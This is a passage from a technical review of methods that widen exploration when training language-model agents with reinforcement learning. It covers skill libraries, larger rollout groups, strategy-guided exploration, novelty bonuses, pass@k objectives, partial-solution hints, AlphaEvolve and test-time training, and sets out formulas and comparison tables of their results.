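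Without experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved no version of this puzzle or of another, "pass the parcel". When it could run experiments for up to 25 rounds, it solved 11% of the first and 20% of the second. The researchers then added a skill library without changing the model's weights. After each batch of puzzles, a language model compared good and bad attempts and wrote down strategies that had worked and mistakes to avoid. With the finished library, Sonnet solved 82.7% and 96% of new versions. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved at most 6% of either puzzle by itself, solved 76% of one and 100% of the other.

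One attempt at the catapult shows what the agent had learned. The target was at 3.50. Following the library, the agent tested a low drop, and the second ball landed too far away, at 4.78. When the agent raised the drop slightly, the ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. According to the library, the catapult can be chaotic, and the next height to test is the midpoint between two such drops. At that height, the ball landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed. An agent that expects small changes to have small effects would have kept adjusting the height a little at a time.

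The library alone was not enough. Averaged over the two puzzles, Sonnet solved 19% with the library but no experiments, and 45% when it also reasoned for longer. When it could try again after learning only whether it had succeeded, it solved 90%, almost as many as with the full set of tools. The agent needed both the general strategy and several rounds with the particular puzzle, and pass@(k,T) is meant to capture this kind of task.

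The strategies themselves were probably not new to the models. Textbooks cover levers and midpoint searches, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that models often know the relevant physics but cannot apply it precisely enough. The models probably didn't know which familiar method to use, or facts about this simulator such as how far a given drop throws the ball. Experiments without the library already succeeded in 11% and 20% of cases, so the library seems to have made occasional successes reliable, much as reinforcement learning does.

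Skills also carried over between puzzles. A library of skills from three easier puzzles raised success on the catapult puzzle from 11% to 44% before the agent had practised that puzzle. Similarly, practice on shorter robot tasks prepared Qwen for LIBERO-Long.

Chandra and colleagues compared the library with GRPO on two easier puzzles, using a 3-billion-parameter model. After the same number of interactions, the library achieved success rates of 23.3% and 12.0%, compared with 20% and 6% for GRPO. GRPO caught up after 3.2 times as much interaction on one puzzle and 1.5 times as much on the other. On these puzzles, written skills therefore helped the model use early discoveries sooner, but ordinary training could achieve the same results with more practice.

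## Methods that widen exploration during training

Ordinary GRPO explores by sampling a small group of rollouts and relies on at least one of them succeeding. Developers can widen this search by sampling more rollouts, varying the agent's plan instead of its wording, rewarding different behaviour, or starting some rollouts partway to a solution. Each approach has raised scores in at least one experiment, but few of these experiments also gave the base model many attempts at the same tasks.

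### More rollouts per task

ProRL, the unusually long training run that Wu and colleagues compared with its base model, stopped producing gains after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per task instead of 16, and 128 tasks per step instead of 512.

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare success, but BroRL's main argument concerns what happens to correct answers that a group misses.

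Treat the model's answer as a single choice from a long list. A sampled correct choice earns +1, a sampled wrong one earns −1, and choices outside the sample earn nothing. Probabilities must add up to one, so an update to the sampled choices also moves all the others. The total probability of the correct choices changes by

$$\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(1-S)\,Q_-A+(1+S)\,Q_+B+S\,(Q_+U_--Q_-U_+)\Big]$$

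Here $\eta$ is the size of the update and $N$ is the number of rollouts. $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ are the total probabilities of the correct and wrong choices. $A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and sampled wrong choices, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums over the unsampled correct and unsampled wrong choices. $S$ is the total probability of the sampled correct choices minus that of the sampled wrong ones.

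The first two terms are never negative, but the third, which Liu and colleagues call the *unsampled coupling* term, can be. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and spreads the remaining 45% over thousands of wrong answers. If it makes one attempt and gives the less common correct answer, the first term inside the brackets is about +0.001 and the third about −0.006. The update therefore makes the model slightly less likely to be right, because it takes probability from the more common correct answer, which was not sampled.

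Larger sample groups are less likely to miss an uncommon choice. With a group of size $N$, a choice with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ on average to the sums of squared probabilities over unsampled choices. At $p=1\%$, a group of 16 misses the choice 85% of the time and a group of 512 misses it 0.6% of the time. Larger groups should therefore help a model keep its less common correct answers, which training with small groups tends to eliminate. They help little with a strategy so rare that even the larger group almost never contains it.

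Liu and colleagues ran both versions on 64 GPUs:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Samples | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per task | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per task | 122.8 | 14.1 million | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts per task | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

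The larger groups took less extra computing time than one might expect from their size. With them, the GPUs generated 72 samples a second instead of 37, partly because attempts at the same task share some of the computation. Larger groups are also less likely to consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures, so 62% of the samples were usable for training, compared with 41%.

The improvement is real but very small. After about 140 hours of training for each version, the one with larger groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher in first-attempt accuracy on more than 10,000 problems. On a few benchmarks neither version improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. They tried no group size between 16 and 512 on a real model, so the experiment doesn't show whether 64 would have done nearly as well. The main results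 also measure only first-attempt success, so they are weak evidence of discovery.

### Choosing a strategy before acting

More samples help less if they all follow the same plan. Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), the method in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, changes how the model produces its rollouts:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2.
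2. It then writes the action at a lower temperature, usually 0.7, so that it carries out the strategy without unnecessary mistakes.
3. With a probability of 25%, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task, along with any error messages, and asks for a different or better one.
4. Less often in most environments, the prompt instead includes a strategy that succeeded, as inspiration for another.

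GRPO then updates the model as usual. After training, the agent works without these reminders of past attempts.

In one phone task, the agent has to create a note whose name ends in ".txt". The app adds ".md" unless the user picks another ending from a menu. In 16 samples from the ordinary policy, the model tapped slightly different points on the file name. With SGE, it tapped several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu. A higher temperature for the taps would mostly have changed where the model tapped on the same button.

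Reflection, by contrast, uses information from a failure. In one programming problem, the task is to find where two people can meet if each can move only to a taller building further right. The model's first strategy was to look for a building to the right of both people. After this strategy failed its tests, the model reconsidered it and identified a case it had missed, in which one person is already at the meeting place.

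The researchers gave the competing methods the same instruction to write a strategy first, which by itself made little difference. They trained separate models in four environments and tested them on tasks left out of training:

| Environment | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks described in text | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
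| Calling app functions | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The best evidence of discovery comes from the 606 programming problems used in training. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 69% of them at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. SGE reached a first-attempt success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best competing method. An average success rate of 73% requires solving at least 73% of the problems, so SGE solved at least 4% of them, or about 24, that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts.

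That comparison is far stricter than most, but it leaves some doubt about what training added, because the base model made those attempts with ordinary sampling and no reflection. Using two temperatures raised the untrained model's pass@16, so with the complete SGE procedure it might also have solved some of the 24. To separate the effects of better sampling and learning, the researchers would need to give the untrained model the same reminders and error messages that the trained one received during training.

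A second set of experiments used 144 programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Mixed temperatures worked better than a uniformly high or low one, and reflecting on failures helped more than reflecting on successes. These results are good evidence about which parts of SGE matter, but weak evidence that it helps models discover new strategies, because the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model that might have solved many of the problems before training.

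SGE also depends on a model that can generate useful alternative strategies. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored close to zero with or without it. Writing a strategy before every action takes time, and the tasks tested took only tens of steps. An agent that works for hours would need to summarise its past strategies before it could reflect on them.

### Bonuses for novelty and randomness

Developers can also change the reward instead of the prompts. A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for unfamiliar behaviour even when it fails, so eight failed attempts in a group no longer all receive the same reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* classes these bonuses as "intrinsic motivation", which it treats as a separate form of exploration from temperature, entropy, tree search and curricula.

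Random network distillation measures novelty by training one network to predict the output of a second, small network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is usually small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. In the SGE experiments, the researchers applied this method to the model's internal state at the end of each action and gave the bonus only to failed attempts. On the programming problems, the model's wording became more random, but it did worse than with ordinary GRPO and never exceeded the base model's ceiling.

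They also tried adding a bonus for entropy to each token's advantage $A$:

$$A' = A+\min\left(0.4\,H,\ \tfrac{1}{2}|A|\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that token. Capping the bonus at half the advantage stops it from turning a bad score into a good one. But if every rollout in a group fails, $A$ is zero and so is the bonus, so this version does nothing on tasks that the model always fails, where it most needs to explore.

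*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct entropy bonus, which still acts when every rollout fails. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. The bonus made the model's token choices increasingly random until training could no longer recover, and the model solved no more of the problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

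Relaxing GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability did no better. Qu and colleagues think one large update toward an unlikely solution takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without teaching it the new solution properly, so its next attempts are mostly noise. The SGE paper also found a higher limit harmful in all four of its environments. However, BroRL uses a higher limit, so the effect probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

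Some bonuses are based only on results. One method discussed in the SGE paper adds a UCB bonus for rare final answers, much like the bonus for rarely pressed buttons in a bandit problem. Answers to a mathematics question can be counted, but an agent can reach a goal through an unlimited number of action sequences, so the method could not be used on the paper's tasks. Agents would need a coarser count. Zhai and colleagues tried one such count with a bonus for retrieving a new set of paragraphs, but it did not clearly help.

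### Training for success in several attempts

A *pass@k objective* rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. The gain from a small increase in the success rate $p$ is then

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Training on this pass@k objective instead of the average success rate multiplies each problem's gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=8$, this factor is about 7.5 when $p$ is 1% and 0.06 when $p$ is 50%, whereas under the usual objective it is always 1. The pass@k objective therefore puts more weight on problems that the model rarely solves and very little on making a fairly reliable solution more reliable. This could slow the narrowing that occurs when one successful approach crowds out the others.

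Training on pass@$k$ still can't get learning started when every attempt fails. On the hard problems Qu and colleagues tested, performance got worse as $k$ increased, even when measured by pass@8. They point out that this objective gives some of the credit for a success to the failed attempts sampled alongside it. When successes are already rare, this makes them stand out less from the failures.

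Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, reward differences between attempts more directly. They add a number from 1 to 5 to the prompt, as in "Strategy 3", and train the model to respond differently to each number. After training, they sample one answer for each number. The extra reward for a response is

$$r=\sum_t \ln\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

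Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ the strategy number and $y_t$ the next token, given the tokens before it. If a token has a probability of 80% under strategy 3 and 5% under each of the other four, the average is 20% and the token earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A token equally likely under all five earns nothing.

Trying different strategies helps because one can succeed where another fails. If a model makes two independent attempts that each succeed half the time, both fail 25% of the time. If one strategy instead succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, the average success rate is still 50%, but both fail only 16% of the time.

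Shah and colleagues first tested this on a small puzzle. Given three single-digit numbers, a model had to combine two of them to make the third. After ordinary GRPO, it solved 79.3% of puzzles whether it had one attempt or five, because it gave nearly the same answer every time. With the extra reward, it solved 89.7% within five attempts but only 39.0% on the first. The extra reward therefore helps if a program can pick out the correct answer from several attempts, but hurts an agent that gets only one.

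On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, the results depended on the model. The table gives the change in the share of problems solved in five attempts, in percentage points compared with the base model:

| Model | Reward for correctness only | Rewards for correctness and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | +5.2 | −9.8 |

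Shah and colleagues left out runs in which training had clearly gone wrong, so a developer would probably get somewhat worse results. The method also did not generally improve the models' performance on programming problems they had not trained on.

Rewarding Qwen only for varying its attempts, without checking any answers, still raised its five-attempt score by 5.2 points. Since the reward carried no information about which answers were right, it must have elicited abilities the base model already had. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a pass@k objective improved both first-attempt and repeated-attempt accuracy, so rewards of this kind may be worth using on problems the model sometimes solves.

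### New wording and new strategies

A model can earn the UpSkill reward without changing strategy. It could begin one answer with "Let's work through this" and another with "First, consider the numbers", then do the same calculation in both. The reward measures how well the text matches the strategy number, and wording is the easiest thing to change. Shah and colleagues prove that increasing the differences this reward encourages leads to better pass@k, but the proof assumes that responses which differ more also differ more in their chance of success, which isn't true when only the wording changes.

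To check for real differences, researchers need to look at what the responses do. In the number puzzle, Shah and colleagues counted how often the model used each arithmetic operation. The model trained with the extra reward favoured different operations for different strategy numbers, whereas the model trained without it used nearly the same mix for all five. This is convincing for a small puzzle, where the operation is most of the plan, but GSM8K has no such simple count. Shah and colleagues also tried a reward that compares the meaning of responses instead of their tokens, but the results were statistically insignificant or worse.

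In SGE's programming experiments, each distinct set of failed tests counted as a different outcome. Two programs that differ only in their variable names fail the same tests, so they count once. SGE produced more distinct outcomes during training than GRPO. The count is an imperfect measure of strategy, since two programs can use the same algorithm with different bugs, or different algorithms that fail the same tests.

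Reading the strategies does not replace such a check. As an example of diversity, the SGE paper shows two strategies for finding the median number of distinct values across all stretches of a list. According to the caption, one strategy counts by enumeration and the other uses binary search. As printed, both use binary search with a sliding window, so they are the same algorithm in slightly different words.

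### Starting from part of a solution

If the model never reaches a reward from the beginning, it can start closer to the end. Qu and colleagues' method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), uses human solutions for this:

1. Cut the human solution to a hard problem at evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
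3. Train with GRPO on two versions of the problem, one with this opening in the prompt and one without it.

The model reads the human text but trains only on what it writes afterwards. The aim is for it to learn how to finish from a promising position and later reach a similar position by itself. A coding agent could learn in the same way from a half-written test that already sets the clock to half past midnight in Tokyo. Once it has learned that such a test exposes the invoice bug, it still has to think of changing the clock, but it no longer has to find the rest of the solution at the same time.

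The results on the hard training problems were as follows:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Imitating complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating a human opening and the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO, with as many easy problems added | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| POPE, with as many easy problems added | 14.3% | 38.9% |

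With 16 attempts at each problem, a model trained with POPE solved about 10 percentage points more of these problems than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Training the model to imitate the human solutions worked badly, perhaps because people write short, polished solutions, while the model reasons by trying things and correcting itself.

The first row shows that a problem can easily be classed as hard just because the base model was unlucky. The researchers kept only problems that the base model had failed 128 times, yet it solved 7.4% of them within 16 new attempts. Ordinary GRPO, with no help, raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, a much larger gain than POPE added, so many of these problems were evidently within reach of ordinary training.

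Adding easy problems made ordinary GRPO worse on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training improves performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of those that don't yet. In an experiment with only one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one sped it up slightly. This fits the *Manufactoria* results, where practice on easier puzzles helped only if they resembled the harder ones. The experiment also suggests that Tang and colleagues' robot benefited from easy tasks because those tasks used much the same movements as the longer ones.

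Another experiment supports the idea that the model connects its own reasoning to the human opening. The model often goes back over the opening before continuing. When Qu and colleagues told it to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening, it solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. Going back over the opening seems to teach the model how to reach the same point by itself.

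The opening of the human solution may contain the one idea that the model could not find. In that case, POPE supplies the idea and reinforcement learning trains the model to use it, so the model doesn't discover it. But training with hints also improved the model's performance on problems without them. When both training mixtures included about 1,000 easy problems, POPE raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, from 60.1% to 70.4%, but gained only half a point on the easier AIME 2025. These scores don't show whether the model learned a new strategy or became better at using old ones.

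POPE requires a solution to every hard problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. Qu and colleagues also expect it to fail when the model doesn't know enough to understand the hint.

### Skill libraries inside the training loop

A skill library can give similar help without containing the solution to a particular task. Three projects in 2026 put one inside the training loop and tested it on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as finding an apple, heating it and putting it on a table. The projects differ mainly in who writes the skills.

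*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's o3 to write skills for a weaker model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is being trained. The skills are short pieces of advice based on the smaller model's successes and failures, such as making sure the first of two objects is secure before looking for the second. Before reinforcement learning begins, the smaller model learns to use the skills by imitating demonstrations that o3 also writes. During training, o3 adds skills for the kinds of task the smaller model still does badly, and the library grows from 55 skills to 100.

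The trained agent succeeded in 89.9% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. Xia and colleagues credit the whole difference to the skills, but their agent also had demonstrations from o3, which the GRPO agent lacked. Without the demonstrations, their system reached only 65.2%, so the skills alone do not explain its lead, much of which seems to come from knowledge passed on from o3.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, start with an empty library and have the agent write its own skills, each from a successful attempt. The agent also learns to search the library and to choose among the skills it finds. For writing a skill, it receives the reward

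$$R = r-\hat U$$

where $r$ is 1 if the current attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\hat U$ is the recent success rate associated with the best skill retrieved for the task. If that rate is 95%, another success adds only 0.05. If it is 20%, a success adds 0.8. The reward therefore favours skills for situations that the library handles badly. It doesn't measure whether the new skill helps anyone later, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge would be the ideal test.

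The agent with a skill library succeeded in 97.5% of tasks, compared with 80.9% for a version trained on the same budget without one. Each training step took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with GRPO. No outside model supplied the skills, so the improvement came from the agent's own experience. The library lets the agent reuse an idea from one chore in another. But a skill enters the library only after a success, so the library cannot produce the first success if every attempt at every related task fails.

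The third project, *RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tests new skills before accepting them. Within each GRPO group, some rollouts use the current skill library and others use a proposed revision. Both use the same task and model, so the comparison is fair, and the test needs no extra rollouts. If the new version has succeeded in 6 of 8 attempts and the old one in 4 of 8, the chance that the new one is better is about 83%, and the system gives it about that share of the next rollouts. Older results gradually count for less because the model is changing. After every five training steps, the system keeps the better version.

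| Version of the system | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 75.3% |
| Accepts every proposed skill | 62.7% |
| Tests skills written by the 4-billion-parameter model being trained | 85.0% |
| Tests skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

Untested skills did more harm than good, as they had when the robot agents in *Skeptic* stored false claims of impossibility. The third row helps separate the effect of exploration from that of supplied knowledge. When the small model wrote the skills itself, the system kept 9.7 points of its 14.5-point lead over GRPO, so most of the benefit did not depend on having a stronger model write them.

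The main results for all three systems don't show whether the agents found new strategies, because they report success rates without giving the base model hundreds of attempts. ALFWorld may also be too easy to test this, since untrained Qwen2.5-7B already succeeds in 14.8% of its attempts. Its lowest success rate is 2.8%, on tasks that involve cooling an object. If every cooling task had about that success rate, the model would solve 97% of them within 128 attempts. Like the libraries built with frozen weights, these three systems may mostly make occasional successes more reliable.

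### Gains, costs and tests of novelty

The gains in this table come from different models and tasks, so their sizes are not comparable across rows. Each gain is relative to ordinary reinforcement learning in the same study unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Test of novelty | Gain | Main extra cost | Large-sample comparison with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BroRL | None beyond first-attempt accuracy | 0.33 points across more than 10,000 problems | About a third more samples, in slightly less time | Not in the main results |
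| SGE | Problems the base model failed; distinct sets of failed tests | 73% against 64% on programming problems used in training | A written strategy before every action | **Yes, 2,048 attempts** |
| Novelty and entropy bonuses, as tested against SGE | Same programming problems | None beyond the base model's ceiling | A second small network for the novelty bonus | **Yes, 2,048 attempts** |
| Pass@k objectives, as tested by Qu and colleagues | Problems the base model failed | Negative | Little | Partly: 128 attempts to select the problems |
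| UpSkill | Arithmetic operations used for each strategy number | From +3.2 to −15.0 points in five attempts on GSM8K | Scoring every response under five strategy numbers | No, five attempts |
| POPE | Problems the base model failed | 9.6 points in pass@16 on problems used in training | A human solution to every hard problem | Partly: 128 attempts to select the problems, then pass@16 |
| SkillRL | None beyond success rate | 12.3 points on ALFWorld | Skills and demonstrations from o3 | Not in the main results |
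| Skill1 | Spread of the skills in use | 16.6 points on ALFWorld over the same system without a library | 1.3 to 1.7 times GRPO's time per step | Not in the main results |
| ReSkill | Tasks and settings absent from training | 14.5 points on ALFWorld | A model to write and revise skills | Not in the main results |

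## Searching for solutions nobody has found before

POPE needs a human solution to every hard problem, and several of the skill libraries came from a stronger model. Nobody has a solution to an open problem, so a search must rely on scoring its own attempts. It therefore works best where a program can score any proposed answer, for example by timing a piece of code.

A record on such a problem does not by itself show that a model has found a new strategy. Someone may beat a published bound just by running a standard optimisation method for longer than anyone else has.

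### Evolving programs with frozen weights

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, leaves the model's weights unchanged and improves a collection of programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions and supplies a starting program, which can be very crude.
2. The scaffold picks a program from its database to improve, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
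3. A language model proposes a change, usually as a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones.
4. The scaffold applies the change and scores the new program. It can run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

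The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The language models improved a search program, which then found the procedure. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

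Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with better models. It needs only thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of what looks like the system's discovery may therefore come from how these experts defined the problem.

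Several open-source versions of AlphaEvolve followed, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents perhaps the strongest open successor, which beat both on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets and equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is looser because it sets new runs against published scores. AlphaEvolve has also kept improving, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses in physics and power grids, so it is hard to say which system is now best.

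### Training on the problem itself

If the model's weights are frozen, anything learned during the search has to fit into the next prompt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to train the model on the one problem they want to solve, while it is solving it. They call this TTT-Discover, short for "test-time training to discover". It doesn't matter if the trained model is useless for anything else, because the goal is the single best solution it produces during training.

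That goal calls for a different objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it favours a safe approach over one that usually fails and occasionally sets a record. TTT-Discover maximises

$$J_\beta=\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how much the highest rewards count. Suppose one approach always scores 0.9, while another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.2 the tenth time. The safe approach has the better average, 0.9 against 0.57. With $\beta=10$, however, it gets a $J_\beta$ of 9.0 and the risky one gets 9.7.

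Within a group of attempts, each attempt has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}\left(e^{\beta R_1},\dots,e^{\beta R_G}\right)}-1$$

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Take four attempts that score 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.7, so GRPO would reinforce the last three. With $\beta=20$, the advantages are −1.0, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, and training reinforces only the best attempt.

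No single value of $\beta$ worked well everywhere. A large $\beta$ makes training unstable early on, and a small $\beta$ leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust $\beta$ for each starting point by limiting how far an update may move the policy.

The other half of the method chooses where each attempt begins. TTT-Discover stores earlier solutions and gives the model one of them to improve, choosing the solution $s$ with the highest value of

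$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward so far among attempts that started from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if there have been none. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store, $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the number of times it has built on any solution, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. When $T = 99$, the second term is $10\,c\,P(s)$ for a solution with $n(s) = 0$ and $c\,P(s)$ for one with $n(s) = 9$. AlphaZero's search used a similar preference for promising but rarely visited moves, but it used the average outcome where $Q$ here uses the best one.

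Each run trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step, or 25,600 in all. A run cost about $500.

### The same model with the same number of attempts

For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled 25,600 independent attempts at each problem from the untrained model. On some problems, they also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts.

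| Problem | Better scores are | Best human result | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | **0.380876** |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | **1.50287** |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | **0.9591** |
| Removing noise from blood-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | **0.71** |
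| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | **1,161** |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | **567,062** |

The Erdős problem starts by splitting the whole numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size. For each possible difference, one counts the pairs, with one number from each set, that have that difference. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. The autocorrelation inequalities are related problems about how evenly one can spread a function's overlap with itself. TriMul is a calculation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the task is to write a faster GPU routine for it.

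TTT-Discover did best in every row, although its result on the second autocorrelation inequality fell short of the 0.9610 that a later version of AlphaEvolve had reached. It also did not beat the best human routine in another GPU contest.

The last three columns use the same model and the same number of attempts, so neither a stronger model nor more sampling explains the differences between them. The comparison is unfair to OpenEvolve, though, because its prompts grew so long that many replies hit the context limit before the model had finished. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the long prompts to stay faithful to the original program, but a scaffold with shorter prompts might have done better.

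Surprisingly, the untrained model beat the previous record on the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, just by repeated sampling. It found a new result without training or an evolutionary search. After training, the model beat the old record by more than twice that margin.

The independent attempts and TTT-Discover differ in two ways, because only the latter trains the model and reuses earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated these on the TriMul problem:

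| Training objective | Where attempts start | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Favouring the best, adaptive $\beta$ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | From stored solutions | 2,061 |
| Average reward | From stored solutions | 1,986 |
| Favouring the best, constant $\beta$ | From stored solutions | 1,484 |
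| Favouring the best, adaptive $\beta$ | From stored solutions | **1,203** |

Reusing solutions made by far the largest difference, cutting the best time by more than 60% with frozen weights, whereas training from scratch barely helped. But reuse alone did not match the best human time of 1,371 microseconds. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning cut another 75 microseconds, while adding the objective that favours the best attempt cut 858.

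This is the cleanest comparison of frozen and changing weights in the search for new results, because everything else stayed the same. It supports training if the objective suits the goal and the search can build on earlier work. But it covers only one problem, apparently with one run per version, so small gaps such as 75 microseconds may be due to chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

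TTT-Discover also got slightly better bounds on both autocorrelation inequalities than ThetaEvolve, another system that trains on a single problem. ThetaEvolve used an 8-billion-parameter model, while TTT-Discover used a weaker version of that model and fewer attempts. Both systems change the model's weights, so the result is evidence for TTT-Discover's objective and its choice of starting points, not for training itself.

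### New records from familiar strategies

The fast TriMul routine is a discovery at 25,600 attempts by the definition used so far, because the base model never came close to it and nobody supplied it. It is less clear whether the routine uses a new strategy. The contest organisers reviewed the code and found an approach "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". Like the leading human entries, it merges small operations so that the chip moves less data, but it also merges some complicated operations that most people had left separate.

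The model changed its approach more on the first autocorrelation inequality. Early in the run, it improved its constructions by following gradients, which lowered the bound to about 1.510. It then switched mostly to linear programming, a standard optimisation method that mathematicians had already used on this problem, and reached about 1.504. It made the last gains by concentrating on the few constraints that were nearly violated. Nobody intervened during the run, whereas people had suggested some of the methods in AlphaEvolve's later mathematical work. Each method the model used is well known in optimisation, so the run resembles the recombination of known parts in the grammar and logic-circuit experiments, but on a problem where people had failed to improve the bound further.

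TTT-Discover's construction for the Erdős problem also differs in kind from AlphaEvolve's, because it is an asymmetric function with 600 steps rather than a symmetric one with 95. A mathematician can check that the new function gives a better bound without knowing how the model found it.

All these problems give a graded score to any valid attempt. A slightly faster routine earns slightly more, so the search can always build on earlier attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their method can't yet handle problems where answers are scored only as right or wrong. It therefore doesn't help the coding agent that fails every test a thousand times. *Manufactoria* training also stalled in that situation.

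### Inventing a research method

Research on AI itself usually gives a weaker signal, because each experiment is slow and its result is noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch took SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and chose agents whose training data predated it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them and analyse the results.

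Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for the extra time. That gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

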